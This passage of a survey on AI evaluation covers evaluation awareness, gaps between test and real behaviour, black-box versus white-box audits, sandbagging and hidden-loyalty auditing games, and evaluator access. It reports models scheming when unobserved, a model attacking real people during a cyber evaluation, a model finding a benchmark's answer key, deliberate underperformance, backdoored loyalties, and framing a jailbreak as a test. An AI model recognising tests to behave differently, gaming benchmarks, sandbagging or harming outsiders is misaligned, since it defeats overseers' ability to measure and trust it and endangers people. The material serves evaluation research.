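Even if the system stays the same, its inputs may reveal that it is being tested. The simplest way to look for evaluation awareness is to search a model's answers and written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, did this in eight settings where models could score well by doing something their developers didn't intend. They found that such remarks were extremely rare, but they call the count a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and most developers show outsiders little or none of the reasoning.

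Rates can be much higher in other tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's spoken awareness of being evaluated rose from 20% to 80% over training. A figure like this would mean much less if the model also suspected a test in most real conversations.

Asking the model directly makes it easier to compare tests with real use. Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed each transcript to a model and asked up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the interaction came from a benchmark or a production setting. The share of answers that indicate an evaluation is the transcript's score:

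$$P(\text{eval}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

Here K is the number of questions, and v_k is 1 if the answer to question k is "evaluation" and 0 otherwise. Models respond differently to the same question, so the researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best set for each model from a pool of 20.

The twelve models distinguished transcripts of evaluations from those of real use with AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUC, and in each closed family, the newest model did best. The comparison matters because raw scores can be misleading. In a side experiment with six models and two questions, transcripts of real coding sessions had an average score of about 0.5, so a model that labels 90% of evaluations correctly may also label many real sessions as evaluations.

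Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on awareness of being tested, since a model that can't tell a test from real use when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. They also found that the choice of transcripts biased the scores. Differences between the models that wrote the real-use transcripts explained 11% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use.

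A high AUC may also reflect format more than an understanding of purpose. The evaluation transcripts in EvalDetectBench lean towards short questions and answers, and the real ones towards coding sessions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of format and purpose in open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On ordinary chat transcripts, the best model had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. When benchmark-style and casual wording were each used for both testing and real use, the best AUC fell to 0.62, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 0.68 to 0.51, which is close to chance. Larger closed models may depend less on format, but the EvalDetectBench figures don't show whether they do.

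Researchers with white-box access can look in a model's activations for signs that it recognises a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite figures Anthropic published from this kind of analysis. These signs appeared in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Vishwarupe and colleagues contrast these figures with the roughly 9% of transcripts in which Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in one alignment test, and conclude that counting only spoken awareness misses a good deal. They are probably right, but the percentages come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much awareness goes unspoken.

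### From recognising a test to behaving differently

None of these measurements shows that a model *acts* on what it recognises. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the quantity that matters for a safety claim, the evaluation differential, as

$$\text{ED} = P_T - P_D$$

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour under test-like conditions and P_D the rate when the same tasks look like real use. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer wants to claim a rate of at most 10% in deployment. If the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the deployment rate is 25% and the claim is false. More runs of the same test would only measure the 5% more precisely.

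Recognition puts a limit on how large the differential can be. If the system is the same in both settings, its behaviour can differ only because its inputs do, so

$$|P_T - P_D| \;\le\; \max_{\text{detectors}}\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$$

TPR is the share of tests that a detector identifies, and FPR is the share of real sessions that it wrongly labels as tests. The maximum is over every possible detector, including ones nobody has built. As a rough illustration, suppose a model's scores for tests and for real sessions follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.89 then corresponds to identifying 81% of tests and mislabelling 19% of real sessions. A model that misbehaved whenever it classified a session as real would do so in 19% of tests and 81% of real sessions. A model with the same ability that didn't use it to decide how to behave would show no gap between the two rates.

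The best evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from experiments that change their awareness and leave the task alone. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained a model not to scheme, and its covert behaviour fell while its awareness of its situation rose. Vishwarupe and colleagues recount that suppressing the model's reasoning about being evaluated then increased covert behaviour, while introducing such reasoning decreased it. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite a similar result from Anthropic's work with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering the model's activations away from stated awareness of being tested made it more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

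But the effect can go the other way. Nayan and colleagues similarly steered Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often it complied with 200 harmful requests. Steering towards "evaluation" made it comply more often and steering towards "deployment" less often, with shifts of 7.5 percentage points. Random changes to the activations had no such effect. One possible explanation is that a model treats a harmful answer as harmless in a test, where nobody will use it.

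In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. So its belief that the targets were simulated can't fully explain the attacks, and may partly have been an excuse.

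In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI directly compared tests with real use on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models had lower success rates in the evaluations than in comparable production situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

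The production tasks were comparable but not identical, so some of the gap could come from a difference in difficulty. The experiment with stated objectives avoids this problem, but a correct objective is also a hint about what to do. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model behaves well whenever it notices a test. Its behaviour seems to depend more on what it thinks the test is for.

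Across models, too, the link between recognition and behaviour is weak. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures over 37 models, including how well a model classifies transcripts, how clearly its activations distinguish tests from real use, and how much the framing of harmful requests changes its behaviour. Only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. With about 35 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.34 to reach significance even without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the study could have missed moderate links. The one significant correlation was strong (−0.79) and in the reassuring direction, since models that were better at recognising evaluations were less swayed by the framing of harmful requests.

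Their framing results give reason to doubt that every change in behaviour is a reaction to being tested. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests in the original wording. Adding a statement that the situation was real lowered this to 12.2%, and adding one that a grader would assess the answer lowered it to 13.2%. If models simply behaved better when they believed they were being tested, these two additions should have had opposite effects. Perhaps any sentence that makes a request sound serious produces more refusals.

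For the newest models, there is less evidence on how awareness of being tested changes behaviour than on the awareness itself. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a figure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge decided that internal signals connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of which way those choices changed, or by how much. The 43% figure is reason to take the problem seriously, but readers can't use it to correct the measured rate of bad behaviour up or down.

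### Which robustness results are most at risk

The newspaper's accuracy figure should carry over to real use about as reliably as any test result can. The classifier receives only the comment, and the test comments are a random sample of the ones it will see in use, so nothing in its input distinguishes a test from real use. The only remaining risk is that the provider changes the system.

Observed failures are also fairly reliable evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the claim "the model can do this under the tested conditions" still holds even if the rate in real use is unknown. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. The Mythos 5 incident is a good reason to do so, because a model that wrongly decides that real people are simulated can make the same mistake after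 release.

Perturbation tests are in between. If a model recognises both the original and the altered question as test items, the effect on the two scores may largely cancel out when the evaluator calculates the drop, though perhaps not completely. Adding typos, for example, might change both a benchmark question's difficulty and whether the model recognises it as a test item, because the question looks more like something a person typed. This probably matters little for a mathematics problem but could matter for a request that the model might refuse.

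Scores on known benchmarks can also be too high because the model recognises the test. In March 2026 Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6, working on a web research benchmark called BrowseComp, guessed from the form of the questions that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it. A customer's own research question has no answer key, so a score raised this way would overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar questions.

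A jailbreak typed by an evaluator can be word for word the same as one typed by a criminal, which leaves the model little basis for telling a test from real use. The attacker can also choose the cues that suggest one or the other. If a model complies more when it treats a situation as unreal, as Llama 3.1 8B did under steering, an attacker can present a request as a test, and an adaptive search should try this too. Nayan and colleagues found that calling a situation hypothetical raised one older model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

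Low failure rates from simulated scenarios where an agent must choose whether to do harm are the results most at risk of not carrying over to real use. The evaluator has invented the emails, the files and the company, and any of them may look fake. If an agent never fails in these scenarios, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate in similar scenarios, but that bound applies to real offices only if the evaluator can also bound the evaluation differential. This is a practical version of the hidden trigger in Srivastava's theorem, with ordinary use as the trigger.

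### What realistic items and deployment data can repair

The inequality above suggests making test inputs harder to distinguish from real ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose running the same model version on a test-like form of each task and on a form that resembles real use, then comparing the results. The evaluator then removes possible signs of a test, such as benchmark-style formatting, one at a time to see which of them change the behaviour. This needs only black-box access. People who don't know which form is which also try to tell them apart. If they can't, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model may detect differences that people miss. Some tasks, such as a competition benchmark, have no form from real use, and for these Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend leaving the claim about deployment undetermined.

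Even if a test is realistically worded, a model may recognise it as a test from its surroundings. In April 2026 AISI described placing OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Testing a model on real inputs removes most of the need to imitate real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation and monitoring of models used inside the company alongside fixed tests. But when a new model continues an old conversation, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, some traces of the earlier model remain. Li and colleagues removed up to nine messages from the end of real conversations and had another model write replacements, and the original model's family still affected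 how much the transcript looked like an evaluation.

Outside evaluators rarely have a provider's logs. They can use public collections of conversations, which may not resemble any one provider's traffic, or ask a customer for data. The newspaper has access to such data because it owns the forum. For an agent, realistic testing is also risky, since a test that uses real systems can hurt real people, as AISI's nearly did.

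Ordinary traffic contains few skilled attacks and few rare disasters, so replaying it can't replace red teaming. Replay is better suited to measuring how much common behaviour, such as an agent's response to a warning, differs between tests and real use. A few hundred pairs are enough to reveal a large gap. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has started to track this gap directly. An evaluator who finds no gap on common behaviour has some reason to trust simulated results for rarer behaviour, though a gap could still exist there.

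## What does access beyond inputs and outputs add?

An evaluator who could look inside the model might find attacks nobody has tried, rare triggers, or signs that the model recognises a test. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur argue that it is the minimum every auditor should have. These claims are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The two groups differ more on how much further access is worth demanding.

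### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so the results depend on their guesses about which inputs matter. A finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out without further assumptions. A developer who knows the test can also correct the model's answers on it without fixing the underlying flaw. When an evaluator does find a failure, the outputs reveal little about its cause, so the developer's main remedy is to train the model on the failing examples, which may not remove the flaw.

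Cen and Alur care more about how directly the evidence shows what a system does. Outputs show this directly, whereas code and training data support only an inference about it. A black-box test also doesn't have to change when the developer changes the architecture, so a regulator could run the same test on every toxicity classifier on the market and repeat it after each update. Such a test costs less than inspecting the internals and exposes fewer trade secrets. Cen and Alur accept that outputs can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that some audits need more access, such as to token probabilities. But they think access to the whole training pipeline is often unnecessary, because an audit meant for many systems can't be tailored to the details of each.

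They suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor first states the claim and who has to prove it, then works out what evidence would decide it. In the newspaper example, an auditor needs only the API and labelled comments to test the claim that the classifier is right on at least 80% of forum comments. Testing the claim that the classifier was never trained on gaming comments requires the training data. Black-box testing cannot establish that no rewrite will get a threat past the classifier, and probably no method now available can. Asking what a particular claim requires seems more useful than asking whether black-box access is sufficient in general, but Casper and colleagues' objection still applies to every claim about the worst case.

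### What each kind of access can answer

Gradients help measure adversarial robustness because an evaluator who has the weights can compute them directly instead of estimating them from many queries. The result is still an upper bound on accuracy under attack, but usually a tighter one. Casper and colleagues add that gradient searches find a different kind of attack, strings that look like gibberish and that a human or a language model would rarely write. Whether these attacks count depends on what the attacker is allowed to send. For example, gibberish is useless to a troll unless it still contains a readable insult.

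With the weights, an evaluator can also attack the model's activations, changing its intermediate results instead of its input. This is easier than attacking through the input, because the altered activations need not correspond to any real text. Withstanding all internal changes of a certain size is stronger evidence of robustness than withstanding a list of inputs. If the model fails, the evaluator still has to find an input that produces the failure.

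Activations can also show what information a model has available. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. If no classifier could predict from the chatbot's internal representations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the chatbot would be very unlikely to tailor its answers to users' claimed politics. But finding information in the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. The activations of the newspaper's classifier almost certainly reveal a comment's dialect, because dialects use different words, but dialect might still not affect the label. To find out whether it does, the newspaper would have to return to measuring accuracy by group.

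Fine-tuning tests whether good behaviour survives further training, which none of the four robustness formulas covers. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. This matters a great deal for models with public weights and for those whose providers let customers fine-tune them. It is irrelevant to attacks by the newspaper's trolls, who can't retrain the model.

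Training data and documentation help an evaluator study distribution shift by showing which data are new to the model. They also help the evaluator decide what to test first. For example, if the people who labelled the training comments were all from one country, the evaluator might start with comments from elsewhere. The developer's own test results show which tests it has already run, and its code can save an evaluator weeks of work setting up a fine-tuning experiment.

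### Attacks with and without gradients

Chen, Li and colleagues ran both white-box and black-box attacks on the same models in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026). Latent reasoning models carry out their intermediate steps as lists of numbers instead of written text. The white-box attack used gradients (the GCG method described earlier) to search for three or five tokens that would make the model get a mathematics problem wrong when placed in front of it. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two sets of school problems, with five-token prefixes.

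| Model | Reasoning | GSM8K, unaltered | GSM8K, attacked | MultiArith, unaltered | MultiArith, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | Latent | 56.0 | 3.9 | 98.0 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Written | 40.7 | 25.3 | 61.0 | 42.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | Written | 77.3 | 61.4 | 98.0 | 95.0 |

The black-box attack put irrelevant sentences containing numbers, from a pool fixed in advance, in front of each problem. A problem counted as solved only if the model got it right with every sentence in the pool. The paper calls this average robustness, but the formula takes the worst case over the pool, much like A_edit. The attack also lowered accuracy considerably, and by more for the latent models.

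The white-box attack was adaptive and the black-box one was not, so the comparison can't show how much the gradients contributed. An adaptive black-box search would have separated the two effects. The white-box results did reveal that CODI is vulnerable to numerical tokens, which appeared in 70% of the successful prefixes against it on GSM8K and in under 1% of those against Llama. When the researchers barred these tokens from the search, the attack reduced CODI's accuracy to 26% rather than 7.8%. Anyone can now test a similar closed model by putting numbers in front of its questions, so white-box work on one model can improve black-box tests of others.

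Gradient-based attacks were more effective on images. Chen and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range, which people can barely see. On a visual search benchmark called V\*, this cut the accuracy of LVR, a latent reasoning model, from 72% to 0.3%, and that of Qwen2.5-VL, the ordinary model it was built from, from 42% to 8.7%. They also tested images optimised against one model on another. On questions that all the latent models had answered correctly, images optimised against SkiLa reduced Monet's accuracy to 0% on V\* but left it at 97% on a second benchmark. SkiLa and Monet share the same base, so even a closely related model can be an unreliable substitute for the target model.

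Gradient attacks on text are much less dependable. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the search is harder because text is discrete, and that some black-box methods and human-written prompts are competitive. Nasr and colleagues often succeeded in attacking AI agents with a search that used no gradients. The DeepSeek model lost just 3 points on MultiArith under the gradient attack. Resisting a good gradient attack would be impressive for an image classifier, but this attack may have been too weak. White-box access lets the evaluator compute the gradient, but it doesn't guarantee that following the gradient will produce a strong attack.

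### Searching for behaviour that somebody has hidden

A harder test of access is to have one team hide something in a model and another try to find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) used this design to study models that deliberately underperform in tests. A red team prepared five models, two that underperformed under certain conditions and three that were benign. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the two that underperformed.

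In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It classified one model out of five correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three benign ones. In the second phase, with another 80 person-hours and the ability to train the models, it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about one time in five, so the first result is poor but doesn't prove that the methods were worse than guessing.

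Neither black-box access nor the limited white-box access of the first phase was sufficient. Probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, correctly indicated deception in one underperforming model across many tasks, but they also gave false positives. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task was more useful, restoring full performance in every underperforming model. It sometimes improved benign models too, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues caution that they had only ten models, including those from an easier trial game, and one blue team, and that models trained directly to underperform may differ from models that come to do so on their own.

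*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers far more models but uses an AI investigator instead of people. Each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B was given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and trained not to admit it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. Each tool was used in 16 runs per model.

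With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box by the study's classification. One had the model continue raw text without the usual chat format (58.0%), another had it write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third had it continue a reply that somebody else had started (51.6%). In each case, a second AI wrote a varied set of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, it did no better with these tools than with chat, succeeding about 35% of the time, largely because it used them badly or not at all. So how the investigator used its access mattered more than any white-box tool did.

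The tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by more than 3 points on the models with stronger training against confession. One tool meant to make a model more honest lowered overall success to 22.3%, because models admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed the false leads. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

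These results are a good reason not to assume that internals will help, but they are a limited comparison of access. The investigator could have the model continue raw text and could write the start of its reply. A typical chat service doesn't permit either, and neither does the newspaper's classifier. The white-box tools didn't include fine-tuning or gradient searches. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is also a small model, and a better one might make more of the same information. Sheshadri and colleagues found cases where a tool showed the right clue, such as features related to competitive programming, and the investigator didn't follow it up.

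Even the right black-box tools can fail if the evaluator doesn't know what to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5 to favour a particular politician in harmful ways, but only under narrow conditions. When those conditions held, the models showed the behaviour in about 70% of conversations. They then tried five black-box techniques at several levels of prior knowledge, collecting 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level.

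| What the evaluator knows | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The conditions that activate this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not the conditions | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |

By the rule of three, zero detections in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, but every technique produced zero detections on every model. An automated auditing agent did no better without the politician's name. When it knew both the name and the conditions, it drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. However, the smallest untrained model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations, so an auditor without such a comparison would have wrongly judged an untrained model to be loyal.

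An evaluator could try one politician after another, but testing 100 politicians under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations. Searching the training data took far less work. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. When an eighth of the data promoted the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from that part. When the share was about 3%, one of the three with the highest rating did, which would still be enough to start an investigation. They warn that a careful attacker could disguise the data. They didn't test any white-box methods, so their results show a weakness of black-box audits but don't show that gradients or activations would have done better.

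### When asking works better than looking inside

A model's answers can be more informative than its activations about ordinary mistakes, which nobody has tried to hide. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) asked a model about 50 follow-up questions after it answered a question, such as whether it thought its answer was correct. They recorded the probability of "yes" for each follow-up and trained a linear predictor on these probabilities to tell right answers from wrong ones.

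On mathematics and programming problems, the predictor had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.79 for two OpenAI models. On open-ended questions, it often beat a linear predictor trained on the same model's activations. On yes/no questions, it was 93% accurate at telling an ordinary GPT-4o mini from one instructed to answer wrongly. It was also 100% accurate at telling the ordinary model from one instructed to plant bugs in code.

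The method is grey-box by the narrow definition because it uses token probabilities. With text alone, the evaluator would have to estimate each probability by repeated sampling. Ten samples for each of 50 follow-ups would take 500 queries per item, and having a person check the answer may be cheaper. Training the predictor also requires answers already marked right or wrong.

The result doesn't mean that less access is better, because anyone with the weights can ask follow-up questions too. Sam and colleagues beat one use of the internals, a linear probe of the last token's activations. In general, more access can do harm only if it leads the evaluator to waste time or trust a misleading tool, as happened in *AuditBench*. A model with simple instructions to answer wrongly is also much easier to catch than the models in the sandbagging game, which were built to withstand an audit.

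### How much does Srivastava's white-box bound prove?

Srivastava, who proved that black-box tests can miss hidden triggers, also has a theorem about white-box access. It assumes a probe that reads the model's internals and flags inputs on which a trigger is active. Let α₁ be the share of triggers it flags and α₀ the share of other inputs it rightly leaves alone. The probe's quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, so a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds has a quality of 0.8. To estimate the average harm in real use to within ε_R, with a failure probability of at most η, the theorem says that it is enough to have

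$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

inputs from real use and the same number from the test distribution. For a quality of 0.8, an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.05, this comes to about 62,000 of each. Unlike the number of random queries needed to find a trigger, it doesn't grow as triggers become rarer in the test.

The first step corrects the share of flagged inputs for the probe's errors, in the same way as for an imperfect judge. For example, if the probe that is right 90% of the time flags 18% of real inputs, an estimated 10% are triggers. But this correction requires a working probe whose two error rates the evaluator knows. Measuring those rates requires a collection of known triggers, which is what the black-box evaluator was looking for.

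The theorem also gives the white-box evaluator inputs from real use, which the black-box evaluator in the earlier theorems doesn't have. Somebody with such inputs could send them to the API, score the harm in each answer and take the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava's own proof relies on, this needs only

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2\varepsilon_R^2} \approx 740$$

inputs for the same error and failure probability, and no probe. The apparent advantage of looking inside comes from the data.

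The proof also contains a mistake. Suppose that triggers make up 10% of real inputs and always cause a loss of 1, while other inputs cause none, so the true average harm is 10%. Srivastava takes the average loss on flagged and on unflagged inputs and corrects both for the probe's errors, but the correction ignores how many inputs are in each group. With the 90% probe, the estimate settles at about 1.2% no matter how many samples the evaluator collects, so it misses the true value by well over the promised 5 points. Weighting the two averages by group size fixes this, but if both averages come from real inputs, the probe then cancels out and the estimate is just the plain average over all the answers.

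A probe could still be useful where individual answers look harmless, or where scoring them takes a lot of work. By the same inequality, estimating how common triggers are to within 5 percentage points would take roughly 1,150 real inputs, and nobody would have to judge an answer. The evaluator would still need to know the probe's error rates.

### The access that evaluators get in late 2026

Most outsiders still have only API access. Casper and colleagues note that calls for audits often don't specify what access the auditor should have, and that companies have lobbied to limit it. Some laws require independent audits of particular systems, such as New York City's rule on bias in automated hiring tools, but these laws wouldn't help the newspaper obtain its supplier's training data.

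The European Commission has more power. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through an API or by further technical means, including source code. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give no right of access to researchers the Commission hasn't appointed.

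Everyone else depends on agreements with developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has had several with Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report, which is outside-the-box access without any queries. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They couldn't have learned this by querying the model, because the monitoring isn't part of it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

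Even preparing records for an outsider can reveal failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, the company noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case, from January.

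The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes a later expansion of access, which Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and the company cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. This resembles a proposal by Casper and colleagues for auditors to work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, so that the weights stay on site.

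The first results appeared on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A black-box result is easier to check because anyone with an account can resend the same prompts.

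## How should a limited budget be divided among these measurements?

An evaluator with only an API account can run perturbation tests, group tests, shift tests, automated attacks and human red teaming, but probably can't afford to do all of them thoroughly. If a good result on one predicted a good result on another, the evaluator could skip some.

### Can one measure stand in for another?

Even two tests of the same kind may give conflicting results. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied this for distribution shift in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo 2, on up to 128 examples of a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. At intervals during training, they measured accuracy on a test set that matched the training data and on seven that didn't. For each shifted test set, they calculated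 something much like effective robustness, except that the prediction comes from checkpoints of one model instead of from many models. They then correlated these values for each pair of shifted test sets. Some pairs correlated positively and others negatively, and the sign for the same pair could differ between models. The pattern was no clearer for larger models.

These correlations compare moments in the training of one model, whereas a buyer compares finished models. OPT was also close to guessing on several of the test sets, so the values there must be mostly noise. But shifted test sets also disagree about the finished models. After training on the SNLI data set, the largest OPT and OLMo 2 models scored 96% and 98% on matching test data. On shifted test sets, OPT was 16 points ahead on SciTail and 20 points behind on PAWS. Someone who ran only one of those tests could easily have picked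 the wrong model. The study covers a single task and models that are now old, so it supports using several shifted test sets but doesn't show how much they disagree today.

Natural and adversarial robustness seem more closely related. Across the 121 models in *aiXamine*, out-of-distribution and adversarial scores had a correlation of 0.75. But both scores come from fixed test sets, and the correlation isn't adjusted for general ability. Among the 20 models with the highest overall scores, the ones a buyer would probably consider, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.5.

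Jailbreak resistance seems to need its own test. The *aiXamine* jailbreak score includes an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the attack prompt, so it is closer to an adaptive test. GPT-4o and Qwen3.5-27B scored 86.9 and 86.5 out of distribution, but 51.4 and 99.5 on jailbreaks. Among the same 20 models, the correlation between these two scores is about −0.45. Part of that correlation is an artefact, because a model that did badly on both would be unlikely to reach the top 20, and several of the 20 are closely related Qwen models. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that the out-of-distribution score could replace the jailbreak test. General ability is not a substitute either. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found little or no consistent link between capability and resistance to attack, and attacks succeeded at substantially different rates against OpenAI's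 o3-mini and o4-mini, which were about equally capable.

Attacks collected on an earlier version of a model are also a good place to start when testing a new version, but their earlier ranking isn't reliable. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models to refuse harmful requests and sent each one 3,212 jailbreak prompts. When two models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of the later training examples, the same one of 91 attack templates worked best on both in 67% of pairs. When the models came from different pretraining runs on the same data, that happened in only 27% of pairs. Even so, the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another pretraining run. These models had at most 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

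### What each test needs

| Test | Labels | Training information | Queries | Human hours | Claim that a result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | One per item, if the edits keep the answer the same | None | Items × versions, about doubled by the control for randomness | Few, to check that the edits are fair | At least this share of items fails under some edit of this kind |
| Group | Hundreds or thousands per group, plus group membership | None | One or more per item | Many, nearly all for labelling | The model has about this accuracy for each of these groups |
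| Shift | Hundreds from the new population | None to measure accuracy, a lot to attribute a drop to the shift | One or more per item | Moderate, for labelling | The model has about this accuracy on the new population |
| Automated attack | Enough to check the judge | None | Tens to thousands per goal, sometimes far more | Some, to set up the search and check successes | An attacker with this method and budget can reach at least this share of goals |
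| Human red teaming | A verdict on each claimed success | None | Few compared with a search | Tens to hundreds, from skilled people | People with this skill and this much time can make the model fail in these ways |

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* that judging which model is better requires knowing the task. Deciding which test should get the most money also requires knowing the task.

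### A budget for a customer-service chatbot

Suppose the newspaper also wants a chatbot to answer subscribers' messages about deliveries, refunds and cancellations. It plans to use GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as an efficient model for everyday work. In November 2026, the price on OpenAI's *Flagship models* page was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If a typical query has 1,500 input tokens, including the newspaper's instructions, and 300 output tokens, it costs

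$$\frac{1{,}500\times 2 + 300\times 10}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.006$$

The prices for people's time are illustrative. A label costs $2, enough to pay two people for two minutes each on a message at $30 an hour. A security expert costs $150 an hour. The chatbot has to end each reply with an action from a fixed list, such as "refund" or "pass to a person", so that a program can score the reply by comparing that action with the one in the label.

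The newspaper divides its subscribers into 16 groups, by four age bands and four first languages, and labels 400 messages from each, for a total of 6,400 labels. Even if the chatbot is 80% accurate for every group, the lowest-scoring group will appear about 3.5 points worse than average by chance. The perturbation test needs no new labels because it can reuse 2,000 of these messages, 125 from each group. Testing six altered versions of each message takes 12,000 queries, and running each unaltered message six times to control for randomness takes another 12,000. A small shift test adds 400 labelled messages about a product the newspaper just launched.

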